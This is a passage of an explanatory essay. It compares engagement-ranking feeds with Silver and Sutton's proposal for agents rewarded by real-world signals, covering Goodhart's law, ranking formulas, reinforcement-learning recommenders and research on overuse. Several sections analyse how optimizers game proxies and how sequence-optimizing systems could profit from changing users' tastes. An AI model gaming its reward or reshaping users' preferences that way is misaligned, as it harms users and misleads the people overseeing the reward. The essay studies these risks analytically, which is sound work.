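# What engagement optimization in recommender systems predicts for AI agents rewarded by real-world signals

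## What is a grounded reward, and why compare it with a social media feed?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items (videos, posts, products) a user sees, and in what order. For more than a decade, the large video sites and social networks have trained theirs on measures of user behavior, such as which items people click, how long they watch, and whether they come back the next day. The companies have changed those measures several times when the results disappointed them.

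*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes that AI agents should learn in a rather similar way. Both authors come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Sutton is a Turing Award winner, and Silver, once his doctoral student, led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. Their paper, a preprint of a chapter for an MIT Press book, describes systems that can be called experiential agents. These keep learning for months or years from the results of their own actions, with a reward built from measurements of the world. The paper does not discuss recommender systems, but the companies that run feeds have years of experience with rewards of roughly this kind, and that experience is relevant to the proposal.

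### Reward functions, proxies and Goodhart's law

A reward function is the rule that turns what a learning system observes into a number, and the system learns whatever behaviour makes that number large over time. In chess, a rule that closely matches what people want is easy to write: one point for a win and nothing for a loss. Writing such a rule is nearly as easy in formal mathematics, where software can check a proof line by line. According to Silver and Sutton, DeepMind's AlphaProof started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with such a checker.

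Most goals are unlike this because no instrument measures them directly. The designer has to pick a proxy, something measurable that they hope moves along with the goal. Resting heart rate is a proxy for fitness, an exam mark for command of a language, and minutes watched for how much a viewer got out of a video.

The problem with proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The usual modern version is that a measure stops tracking its target once people optimize for the measure. The psychologist Donald Campbell made the same point about schools in 1976. He wrote that test scores can be a good guide to what pupils know if teachers aim at general competence, but lose that value when the scores become the goal.

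Before anyone optimizes the score on a language exam, pupils with high marks mostly have them because they know the language. Once a teacher or a program searches for high marks, anything that raises them counts, including drilling past papers, which does little for conversation. A more powerful search finds more of these methods. We can't infer from this how soon or how far the measure and the target will diverge, or whether anyone can repair the measure in time. The size of the effect differs between proxies and has to be measured, so "law" is a somewhat too strong word for it.

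### Why take rewards from the world at all?

Developers train today's chatbots partly on human ratings. An expert judges whether an answer is good, or picks the best of several. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement" because the expert rates the answer before anyone has acted on it. For example, a rater can approve a health assistant's advice that no one has followed.

Their objection is mainly about capability. If the reward depends on what a rater thinks of a plan, a plan that works but looks wrong to the rater gets no reward, and the agent never learns it. The agent is therefore limited by human understanding. They argue that it can get past this limit only if the reward comes from what happens after it acts.

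A measurement of that kind is a grounded signal, and a grounded reward is a reward computed from such signals. A health assistant could use resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels, and a language tutor could use exam results. A science agent could use carbon dioxide readings if it works on global warming, or tensile strength measured in a simulator if it is looking for stronger materials. The paper describes such quantities as abundant and lists more than twenty, from error rates and energy consumption to profit, income and pain.

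Human opinion can still count as a grounded signal if it reports a consequence. In Silver and Sutton's usage, a person who eats a cake and says it was tasty gives a grounded signal, as does a user who reports a headache after taking a medicine. Both are describing a result they have experienced, whereas an expert who scores a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging the result. By that standard, a viewer who presses "like" after watching a video also gives a grounded signal. A viewer who merely clicks on the video arguably does too, since the click is a consequence of the system showing it.

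Grounding alone does not make an agent useful to any particular person. Silver and Sutton consider agents that each maximize one signal. They think one signal might even be enough to produce broad intelligence, since achieving a simple goal in a complicated world requires many skills. But they concede that users do not seem able to steer such an agent towards arbitrary goals. They also acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning agents succeeded at Go and video games but never progressed from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. They propose to address these limits by letting the reward function change.

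### The proposal as two nested loops

The user states a broad goal. A neural network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a single number, the reward. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken if the goal is "improve my fitness", and on the user's Spanish exam results if it is "help me learn Spanish". As the agent learns, the user gives feedback, such as how satisfied they are, which adjusts how the network selects and combines these signals.

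Silver and Sutton describe this as a bi-level optimization and give no equations. A simplified version, with a weighted sum in place of the neural network, is easy to write down. Let g₁ to gₙ be the grounded signals and w₁ to wₙ the weights on them. The reward is

r = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

**Inner loop:** for fixed weights w, find the behaviour π*(w) that maximizes the expected total of r over time.

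**Outer loop:** choose the weights w that maximize U(π*(w)), where U is the user's feedback on the behaviour that results.

The weights reach U only by way of behaviour. The user never has to inspect them, or know that they exist.

Suppose a fitness agent is rewarded for extra steps per day (in thousands) and extra sleep per night (in hours), each with a starting weight of 1. It has found two plans. Long walks late in the evening add 5,000 steps but cut sleep by an hour and a half, for a reward of 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. A lunchtime walk adds 2,000 steps and, because the user goes to bed on time, half an hour of sleep, for a reward of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. The inner loop chooses the evening walks. After two weeks, the user reports being exhausted and unhappy with the plan. The outer loop then tries a weight of 3 on sleep. The evening walks now score 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 and the lunchtime walk scores 2 + 1.5 = 3.5,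 so the inner loop switches to the lunchtime walk, and the user's ratings recover.

That is the scheme working as intended. A couple of low ratings redirected weeks of automatic learning, and Silver and Sutton expect this leverage in general: a little human data guiding a lot of autonomous learning. The example also shows what the outer loop has to manage. A low rating contains no information about which weight to change, so the loop must find out by trying. And if the user's real complaint is a sore knee, which neither signal registers, it can only hope that some setting of the two weights happens to spare the knee. (A richer reward function could bring in a new signal, provided something in the world measures it.)

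Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of reinforcement learning agents, reads the proposal in much the same way in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He pictures a second, smaller learning algorithm inside the reward function, which picks coefficients on perhaps a hundred real-world inputs, such as the user's body mass index, a company's profits and the number of Facebook "likes". He warns that this is his impression of a vague description. He thinks the plan would fail because every available setting of the coefficients would produce dangerous behaviour.

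A footnote in the original paper offers a second description of the arrangement, in which the user's grounded feedback is the agent's one overall objective and the weighted reward is an internal tool that serves it. Byrnes doubts that the two descriptions are equivalent, and the difference matters for Goodhart's law. In the two-loop version, the agent optimizes r, while a slower, separate process corrects r based on the results. In the footnote's version, the agent optimizes U directly. User feedback is then another proxy being optimized, and no higher-level process can detect whether users report being satisfied when they aren't.

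### What the authors claim for the outer loop, and what they don't

Silver and Sutton list the adjustable reward as a safety benefit of their approach. They write that a badly chosen reward function can often be corrected gradually by trial and error. Their example is the thought experiment in which a machine told to maximize the number of paperclips turns the whole planet into paperclips. They suggest that signs of human concern would change the reward function long before that point. In their view, people already do this with each other, as when a manager sets a target, sees staff gaming it or neglecting their long-term well-being, and changes the target.

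They caution that, as with human goal-setting, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also accept that agents acting on their own over long periods give people fewer chances to step in, that this will raise certain risks, and that the subject needs more research. Silver was franker on a Google DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes. He said that a person might tell the system they were starting to feel uncomfortable, and the system would shift to a different combination of measures. But he did not want to claim to have the answers, and he thought an enormous amount of research remained.

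The claim that correction will often work is empirical. Correction works only if the harm shows up in the feedback, someone or something traces that feedback to the reward, and the fix arrives before the damage is large or permanent. Nobody has run Silver and Sutton's agents for ten years to measure how often this happens. But social media companies have spent more than ten years giving a powerful optimizer a proxy to maximize, hearing complaints and changing the proxy.

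### The feed as a trial run

Silver and Sutton list "likes", "visits" and "sales" among the possible grounded signals. Social networks train on likes and count visits among their main goals, and online shops consider sales when ranking products.

The clearest account of how this works inside the companies comes from a one-day workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, wrote up the results. Most large platforms, they report, order their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, typically with a weighted combination of several predictions. Their definitions are worth having in full, since the argument depends on keeping these quantities apart:

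- **Engagement** is an action by a user on an item: a click, a like, a comment, a share, or time spent watching.
- **Retention** is about the user and the platform as a whole. It measures whether and how often someone actively chooses to come back, for example by counting daily or monthly users.
- An **item-level survey** puts a question to a user about one particular item, such as whether it was worth their time. A user-level survey asks about the overall experience, or about the person's attitudes.
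- A **user control** is a setting that changes what the user will see later: "see less like this", blocking an account, muting a word.

Cunningham and colleagues classify likes as engagement, although a like also influences the feed, because a like is a social act that other users can see. The purpose of a control is to change the feed directly. Surveys differ from both because a platform normally shows them to a random sample of users, while a small minority of users produces most of the clicks and button presses.

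A holdout group is a set of randomly chosen users from whom a company withholds a change for a long time, so that it can compare them with everyone who received the change. This comparison can reveal effects that take months to appear, which a two-week test would miss.

With these terms the resemblance to the two loops becomes fairly exact:

| On a platform | In the proposed agents |
|---|---|
| Engagement data (clicks, likes, watch time) | Grounded signals, g |
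| Weights in the ranking formula | Weights in the reward function, w |
| Software that picks items to score well on that formula | Inner loop |
| Satisfaction surveys and user controls | User feedback, U |
| The company's changes of metric | Outer loop |

The pairing is a hypothesis that could fail in several places, and the bottom row is the weakest. Cunningham and colleagues point out that "the platform maximizes X" can refer to any of four levels. The lowest level is the predictions inside the ranking formula, such as the probability that a given user clicks on a given item. Next are the one- or two-week tests that decide whether a new feature launches, then teams' goals over six to twelve months, which the company checks against a holdout group, and finally company-wide figures such as daily users and revenue. A platform therefore has several outer loops, all run by people, and the highest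 often serves the business, whereas the proposal's outer loop serves the user. If feeds went wrong because the companies wanted revenue, their history is weak evidence about an agent whose overseer only wants the user to be satisfied.

Some grounded signals may also hold up under optimization much better than engagement did, because a person can't lower their resting heart rate as easily as they can press "like". An agent could also have a separate reward function for each user, whereas a feed usually applies much the same formula to millions of people. These differences suggest that predictions based on feeds are too pessimistic.

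The range of available actions suggests the reverse. A recommender system can do little except choose the next item to show. The agents that Silver and Sutton have in mind would run code, operate computers through the same interfaces people use, and plan over months, so they would have many more ways to change a number without improving what it stands for. If a proxy diverged from its target when the optimizer could only reorder a list of videos, a proxy of similar quality should diverge more when the optimizer is one of these agents.

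## How does a platform turn clicks and watch time into an objective?

Each time someone opens a feed, software has to pick a handful of items out of thousands or millions. The company wants the user to be happy and to come back next year, but those goals don't help it choose between two videos now. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that nobody has a good way to measure how a single recommendation affects long-term goals, whereas platforms immediately record how the user reacts to each item. So they predict engagement and rank items mainly by that prediction.

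### From millions of items to an ordered list

Large recommenders usually work in two stages, because the best ranking models are too slow to run on a whole catalogue. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes YouTube's version, in which one model, the candidate generator, produces a shortlist and a second model ranks it.

X, formerly Twitter, has published a more recent and more complete example. It released the code of its "For You" feed on January 20, 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported, and updated it in May. According to the description that X (2026) supplies with the code, loading the feed sets off roughly these steps:

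1. One component collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another searches everyone else's posts. For this search, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second does the same for each post, and the closest matches go through.
2. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts or containing words that the user has blocked or muted.
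3. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, estimates the probability that this user will take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post. Eleven are actions such as liking, replying, reposting or pausing over the post. The other four are pressing "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post.
4. A weighted sum turns the fifteen probabilities into one score. Further adjustments lower the scores of repeated posts by one author and change those of posts from outside the user's network.
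5. The highest-scoring posts go into the feed, after a last check for deleted posts, spam, violence and gore.

The transformer in step 3 can't compare the candidates with each other. This keeps a post's score independent of the rest of the batch, but it also lets a feed full of one person's posts score very well, so the system corrects for repeated authors separately.

Facebook's feed works similarly but uses many more predictions. Meta says it has thousands of input signals and over 100 prediction models. Some models estimate effects beyond the user's own reaction, such as how many extra comments a post will get if the user shares it. A post ranks lower if the models predict that the user will hide it, report it or react with an angry face.

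Many platforms also include quality scores in the objective. Cunningham and colleagues define these as scores that depend only on the item and not on who sees it, such as spam or toxicity scores. They can come from paid raters, a classifier trained on the raters' labels, or a hand-written rule. A company that gives them significant weight accepts less predicted engagement to pursue another goal.

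The inputs to recommender models have changed a good deal in ten years. *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a blog summary of the paper by Covington and Adams, describes hundreds of features that engineers put considerable effort into building. X claims to have eliminated every hand-engineered feature and to let its transformer work from the user's engagement history, but the model still predicts engagement.

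### The ranking formula

The core of step 4 fits on one line:

score(user, item) = Σₖ wₖ · pₖ(user, item)

Here pₖ is the prediction for action k, usually a probability, though it can be an expected amount such as minutes watched. The weight wₖ is the value the company puts on that action, and Σₖ means the products are added over all actions. Cunningham and colleagues report that a real formula often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments for context.

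A platform can check its predictions against what users do. If a model predicts a 5% chance of a click, users should click about 5% of the time over many showings. But the click data doesn't show how much a click is worth, so someone has to decide that.

In 2023, Twitter published how much its algorithm counts each kind of engagement. Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, called it the first such release by a major social media platform. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* reports that a like counted as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply as 75 retweets if the post's author answered it.

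Two posts with invented probabilities show the effect of these weights. The first has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 27 = 0.077. The second has a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 27 = 0.28. The second post ranks far higher, even though it is one-fifth as likely to get a like. A post that starts arguments could easily have a profile like the second one.

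Scores are also easy to overinterpret. Twitter's code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan points out that this doesn't mean the posts reached two to four times as many people. A post's reach depends on how the first users to see it respond, and on how the system reacts to those responses. The company changed the weights often, so it kept them in a separate file, which it had already changed once by the time Narayanan wrote.

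Narayanan was pleased that the 2023 formula seemed to ignore dwelling, or pausing over a post while scrolling. He thought optimizing for it would promote trashy posts that people can't help staring at but would never choose to share. X's 2026 list of fifteen predictions includes dwelling, but its description gives no values for the weights, so dwelling could count for a lot or hardly at all. For related reasons, Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, doubts in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the release clarifies much.

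Platforms often try to find the weights that would maximize long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to estimate them. Experiments have to be large and long, so a company can test only a few combinations. Three possible values for each of X's fifteen weights would make more than 14 million combinations. Estimates from past data are more precise but biased, because people who comment a lot may be people who would have come back anyway, and it is hard to correct for that convincingly. In practice, the outer loop described in the previous section is slow and uncertain, even with hundreds of millions of users to learn from.

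### Three videos, three winners

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of measure. A platform has room for one of three videos and knows the following about them:

| | Video A | Video B | Video C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a click when shown | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Minutes watched per click | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Viewers who rate it 4 or 5 stars | 80% | 20% | 30% |

B might have a wonderful thumbnail and nothing behind it. C holds people's attention, though most of them don't think much of it afterwards. Fewer people click on A, but those who do are mostly glad they did. Three plausible formulas give three different answers:

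| Score | A | B | C | Top video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click probability | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.08 | B |
| Expected minutes per showing (clicks × minutes) | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.64 | C |
| Expected minutes × share of high ratings | 0.24 | 0.024 | 0.192 | A |

YouTube moved from the first row to something like the second in 2012. The third row needs ratings, which only a small fraction of viewers provide, so a platform has to predict how the other viewers would rate.

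Suppose the company in the example has no ratings and tries to make A rank first by combining clicks and watch time. B ranks first if a click is worth more than 13 minutes of watching, and C ranks first otherwise. A can't rank first with any pair of positive weights, because C beats it on both measures. Even with excellent predictions, engineers would need a new signal to recommend A, the video that viewers rate best. An agent whose reward is a weighted sum of measurements would have the same problem whenever a bad plan beats a good one on every measurement in the sum.

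### What does it mean to "maximize" watch time?

The formula is only the lowest of the four levels of maximizing that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish, and each level has its own typical measures:

| Level | Typical measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Daily users, revenue, share of views going to posts that break the rules | Ongoing |
| Team goal | Change in daily users, views or quality, compared with a holdout group | 6–12 months |
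| Launch test | Change in clicks, views or quality, compared with users who lack the new feature | 1–2 weeks |
| Ranking weight | Predicted clicks on an item, predicted quality of an item | Every time the feed loads |

People often don't say which level they mean. For instance, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute describes companies as tuning feeds to maximize session length, engagement and return visits per day. A ranking formula can include the probability of a click on a post. But return visits per day aren't a property of any post, so they normally influence the feed indirectly, when someone uses test results to decide whether to keep a change.

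Confusing a company's goals with its ranking formula can make the company look better or worse than it is. YouTube tells creators that one of its system's two goals is to maximize long-term viewer satisfaction. That may be a sincere company goal, but creators can't learn from it which predictions the ranking model makes or how heavily each counts. Similarly, a critic who finds watch time in a ranking formula can't conclude that management wants more viewing regardless of the consequences. The company may regularly reject features that increase watch time but reduce something it cares about more.

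A change can also look good at one level and bad at another. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that gave a random group of users a formula with fewer quality terms. The terms against clickbait and ad-heavy pages made the most difference. After one month, these users were more active on most measures, with views up by about 0.4%. After two years, they were less active than other users. The platform would therefore have approved the change based on a launch test but rejected it based on a long holdout.

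If user feedback is to correct an agent's reward, how long it takes to arrive matters a lot. According to Facebook's numbers, an outer loop that relied on one month of results would have moved the weights in the wrong direction.

### From single items to sequences

The ranking formula treats each showing as a separate event. But what someone watches now affects what they will want next, and whether they stay at all. Reinforcement learning handles this by crediting each recommendation with the rewards that follow it:

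Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The reward at step t is rₜ, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a music service can play a familiar hit or a song by an unknown artist (the numbers are again invented). The hit gives a reward of 0.40 now, but the listener is getting bored, so the next two songs will give 0.20 each. The unknown song gives 0.30 now but interests the listener in something new, so the next two will give 0.35 each. A single-item ranker plays the hit. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted reward is 0.742 for the hit and about 0.90 for the unknown song, so a system that learns from sequences plays the unknown song.

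*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes training one of YouTube's candidate generators with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The action is recommending a video, and the state is a summary of what the user has watched. A recommendation earns zero reward if the user doesn't click on it. The researchers describe the aim as maximizing each user's long-term satisfaction, and they added up rewards over 4 to 10 hours.

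Much of their work concerns bias in the training data, which came from the choices of earlier recommenders. They illustrate it with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, where the old system showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. A learner trained on this data without correction chooses items in proportion to their value times how often they appeared. It therefore chooses the best item (10 × 1) only as often as the worst (1 × 10), about 4.5% of the time each, and chooses the two middle items most often, about 14% each. Giving more weight to examples that the old system rarely chose corrects the bias, and the learner then finds the best item.

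In a live test on YouTube, this correction nearly tripled the share of suggestions from outside the most frequently suggested videos. Viewing time did not change significantly, but the number of videos watched rose by 0.53%, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that users were enjoying themselves more. A second correction, which accounted for a page showing many videos at once, then raised viewing time by 0.85% and lowered the number of videos watched by 0.16%. They took this as a sign of a better experience too. Both interpretations may be right, but the paper reports no measure of enjoyment apart from viewing. The gains also can't be added together because each improved system became the baseline for the next test, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out.

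Even here, reinforcement learning only influenced the shortlist, because the system was one of many candidate generators and a separate model ranked what they found. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) argues that two more recent deployments, OneRec and OxygenREC, use reinforcement learning to match the scores of an existing ranker rather than to optimize long-term reward.

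Matveev and colleagues' own system, for music, optimizes over a whole listening session. A like earns 1 point and a song played to the end earns 0.1, with a discount factor of 0.9 per song. They also trained a second model to imitate listeners' reactions, so that the recommender can simulate several possible futures and pick the song that leads to the best one. More simulation produced higher rewards, but those rewards were the second model's estimates, which the search was maximizing. They tested the system on recorded data, so we don't know how real listeners would respond.

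Optimizing over sequences also lets a system gain from changing how its users behave. A single-item ranker treats their tastes as fixed, but a system that earns reward over a whole session gains from any recommendation that makes the user more responsive later. Its reward is calculated the same way whether it has helped them discover jazz or made it harder for them to stop. A horizon of a few hours limits this effect, but Silver and Sutton's agents would have horizons of months or years.

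### Creators also optimize

The videos themselves also change, because the people who make them can see which ones do well. Creators have a strong incentive to look closely, since their biggest hits get far more views than their usual videos. Narayanan cites a 2022 study in which a TikTok account's most popular video typically had 64 times as many views as its median one, and a YouTube account's had 40 times as many. A creator who tries many things and repeats whatever takes off is searching for videos that score well on the platform's metric, even without knowing the formula.

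The results differ with the metric. When YouTube ranked by clicks, misleading and sexualized thumbnails became ubiquitous. TikTok counts watching a video to the end as a strong signal, and clips under 15 seconds still dominated there in 2023, even though the company had dropped its limit on length. Narayanan suggests that short clips did well because viewers are more likely to finish them. He also notes that American politicians learned to be less civil in their posts because it got them more attention. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal analysis of Facebook, which found that in 2019 administrators based mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia ran a substantial share of the most popular American identity-based groups and pages. Their main tactic was to copy posts that had already attracted a lot of engagement.

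Even a fairly good metric can fail once creators adapt to it. In the invented example, suppose the maker of video A pads it so that viewers have to wait for the useful part. They now watch for 15 minutes instead of 6, and the share who rate it highly falls from 80% to 40%. Expected watch time per showing rises to 0.75 minutes, which puts A ahead of C. The score that includes ratings also rises, from 0.24 to 0.30. This much padding raises that score as long as the share of high ratings stays above 32%, so a metric that picked the right video from a fixed set also gives its maker a reason to make the video worse.

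Platforms know about this and partly rely on it. YouTube advises creators to make series, use end screens and keep their titles and thumbnails consistent. It also tells them to ask what their audience likes instead of what the algorithm likes. Those questions have the same answer only to the extent that the metric captures what the audience likes. Meta withholds details of the signals it uses to detect problematic posts so that people can't work around them. One of Meta's prediction models estimates whether a user's reaction to a post will encourage the page behind it to publish more, so the ranking partly accounts for its own effect on how much pages publish.

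Launch tests are poorly suited to measuring how creators respond to a ranking change. A typical test changes the formula for a small fraction of viewers for a week or two. Creators serve viewers in both groups, so a change that affects only a small part of their audience gives them little reason to do anything differently. Most of their response comes after the company has launched the change for everyone. Cunningham and colleagues note that even the platforms' years-long comparisons with chronological feeds measured effects only on viewers, while many publishers report reacting to ranking changes in ways that such experiments miss.

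## Why does optimized engagement come apart from what users want?

Even if creators never adapted to the metric, a feed that maximizes engagement could fail to show users what they want, for three reasons. Software that picks the highest-scoring item from a huge pool tends to pick one whose score is too high. Users often click on things they wish they hadn't. And a system that plans ahead can sometimes get more reward by changing what people want than by giving them what they already want.

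The evidence is uneven. The statistical effect follows from arithmetic, and a large field experiment suggests that people spend more time on social media than they would choose in advance. The evidence that a recommender would learn to change people's tastes comes from simulations.

### Picking the top score from a large pool

Suppose that every video in a pool has a true value to the viewer, but the platform can observe only a score. For 99% of the videos, the value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 9, and the score equals the value. The other 1% are clickbait, with a score of 10 and a value of 0. Across the pool, the correlation between score and value is 0.93, so an analyst who checked the score on a random sample of videos would conclude that it tracks value closely.

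The platform shows the viewer the top-scoring video. How good that video is depends on how many there were to choose from:

| Videos in the pool | Chance that clickbait wins | Average score of the winner | Average value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 63% | 9.6 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

Ranking by score works well when there are ten videos to choose from. With a hundred, the viewer would be better off with a random video, and with a thousand, the top-scoring video is almost always worthless. But the top score rises with each increase, so the platform's metrics keep improving.

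This is an extreme case, because the errors are larger than any real difference in value. If value and error instead both follow bell curves with the same spread, the score is less correlated with value (0.71), yet selecting on it does much less damage. On average, half of a high scorer's lead over the typical video is real and half is error. The top scorer out of ten is about 1.1 standard deviations better than the average video, and the top scorer out of a thousand is about 2.3 better. A platform that could measure value directly would find one 3.2 better in the larger pool, so the error loses some of the possible gain, but the viewer still benefits from having more videos to select from.

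A top score is therefore usually an overestimate, but selecting harder for high scores only leaves the viewer worse off if huge errors are more common than huge value. The correlation over ordinary items is little evidence either way. Huge errors may be more common for clicks, because a misleading thumbnail is much easier to make than a great video.

As with the three videos in the previous section, better predictions of engagement don't help, because people do click on clickbait. The platform needs another signal, such as a quality score. Suppose a filter removes nine out of ten clickbait videos from the pool of a thousand. The average value of the winner rises back to 3.3, which is what the viewer got from a hundred videos with no filter. In this example, keeping that value the same in a pool ten times larger requires a filter that lets through a tenth as large a share of the clickbait,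 and an agent's possible plans form a much larger pool than any video catalogue.

### An impulsive self and a reflective one

Besides being a noisy measure of what people want, clicks may measure the wrong thing. Economists distinguish revealed preference, which is what someone's behaviour suggests they want, from stated preference, which is what they say they want when asked. Platforms mostly rely on revealed preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares them to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have struggled to stop eating them and hope the host takes the bowl away.

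Their model leaves out the profit motive. The platform tries only to make its users happy, but it can observe only what they do. This matters for the comparison with AI agents because otherwise one could attribute the whole history of feeds to advertising.

In the model, a user goes through a stream of items one at a time, and two selves decide whether to continue. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item while it is still interested. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever they could have been doing instead. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q, and once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. But each item has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive self, which moves on to the next item before the reflective self can decide to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of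 the content and q its "span".

The expected number of items viewed is

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the expected net value to the reflective self is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the user wanted and the second covers the items that came afterwards. The reflective self knows how the impulsive self behaves, so it doesn't open the app if S would be negative.

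Take v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so that the user wants five items on average and gains 2 from each. If the platform changes nothing except moreishness, this happens:

| Moreishness, p | Items viewed, T | Net value, S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

Sessions nearly triple in length before the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this sudden exit to going "cold turkey". They prove that engagement along this path peaks exactly where the value to the user reaches zero. A platform that tracked only session length would therefore see its metric improve until the user left.

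Suppose the platform improves its content instead, keeping p at 0 and raising q to about 0.89. The user again views nine items, but the net value is 18 instead of 6. An experiment that measured session length would show the same increase from five to nine items in both cases. More users or longer logs wouldn't help distinguish the two cases, because they differ in which self was choosing, and session length doesn't show that.

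Kleinberg and colleagues also work out when maximizing engagement diverges from serving the user. If the content that maximizes engagement is worse for the user than the best content available, then it is more moreish, or it has a longer span and a lower value per item, or both. Because the second condition doesn't depend on impulsiveness, maximizing viewing can go wrong even on a platform whose users all have perfect self-control. With p = 0 (no impulsive self), q = 0.9 and v = 1.5, the user views ten items for a net value of 5, compared with five items for a net value of 10 in the original case. An example is a long series of tutorials when one short tutorial would have been enough.

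Engagement is a good proxy if no content is very moreish and all content has about the same value per item. For example, suppose p is never above 0.1 and the average value per item is always between 2.9 and 3.1. For a user whose best session is five items long, maximizing engagement then loses at most about 1.3 of the roughly 10 points available.

Moreishness isn't always bad, since the things that grab people may also be things they value. If v rises with p, as in v = 3 + p, the user is best off when p is about 0.55, so a platform would be making a mistake if it removed everything moreish. Beyond that point net value falls, reaching zero at about 0.94, while sessions grow to nearly 20 items.

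This is a theory of what could happen, with no data from any real platform. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the reflective self's preferences are the user's actual preferences, which someone who thinks idle scrolling is a good way to spend an evening will not accept. But the model does suggest measuring the gap between how long people want to spend on a platform and how long they do spend.

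### How much use would people not choose in advance?

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment that comes close to measuring this gap. The researchers used Facebook and Instagram ads to recruit about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment began early in the coronavirus pandemic and focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants answered four surveys, three weeks apart, and the researchers tracked their phone use for another six weeks.

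Some participants, chosen at random, could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They reduced it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with the control group. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less for the next three weeks and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. This suggests that social media use is habit-forming, since the reduction partly lasted without payment.

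Some participants, chosen by a separate random draw, got a tool for limiting their own use. They could set a daily limit for each app, starting the next day, and usually couldn't override it on the spot. Although nobody paid them to do so, 78% set limits tight enough to constrain them and kept these until the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average for three weeks of access to the tool, which suggests that they didn't always stop using apps when they meant to.

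In the best-known result, self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, which is more than one would expect from either of these figures. Allcott and colleagues got this estimate from an economic model fitted to the experiment. The 22 minutes are the direct effect of giving people a limit. If using an app today makes someone want it more tomorrow, each lapse also causes some later use, which the model adds up over the long run. The estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how quickly habits fade, though most of the alternatives the researchers tried gave higher numbers.

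The sample wasn't representative of American adults, and reweighting it to make it more so also raised the estimate. But the surveys guided participants in setting limits that matched their ideal screen time, and the researchers expect the tool would have had a smaller effect without that guidance.

The effect also varies widely between participants. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. It notes that short videos have become much more popular since 2020, so the figures may be out of date. The participants were adults with an average age of 34, while much of the public debate is about children.

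The experiment varied payments and limits but not the ranking, which is its main limitation for this comparison. It shows that people spend more time than they would choose to, but not how much of the 48 minutes comes from engagement-based ranking rather than notifications, friends, or having a phone within reach. People might overuse a chronological feed as well.

### But people choose to watch

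People who defend optimizing for engagement usually argue that nobody forces viewers to watch. On this view, someone who spends an hour on YouTube has shown how much they valued it, and a researcher who says otherwise is substituting their own taste for the viewer's.

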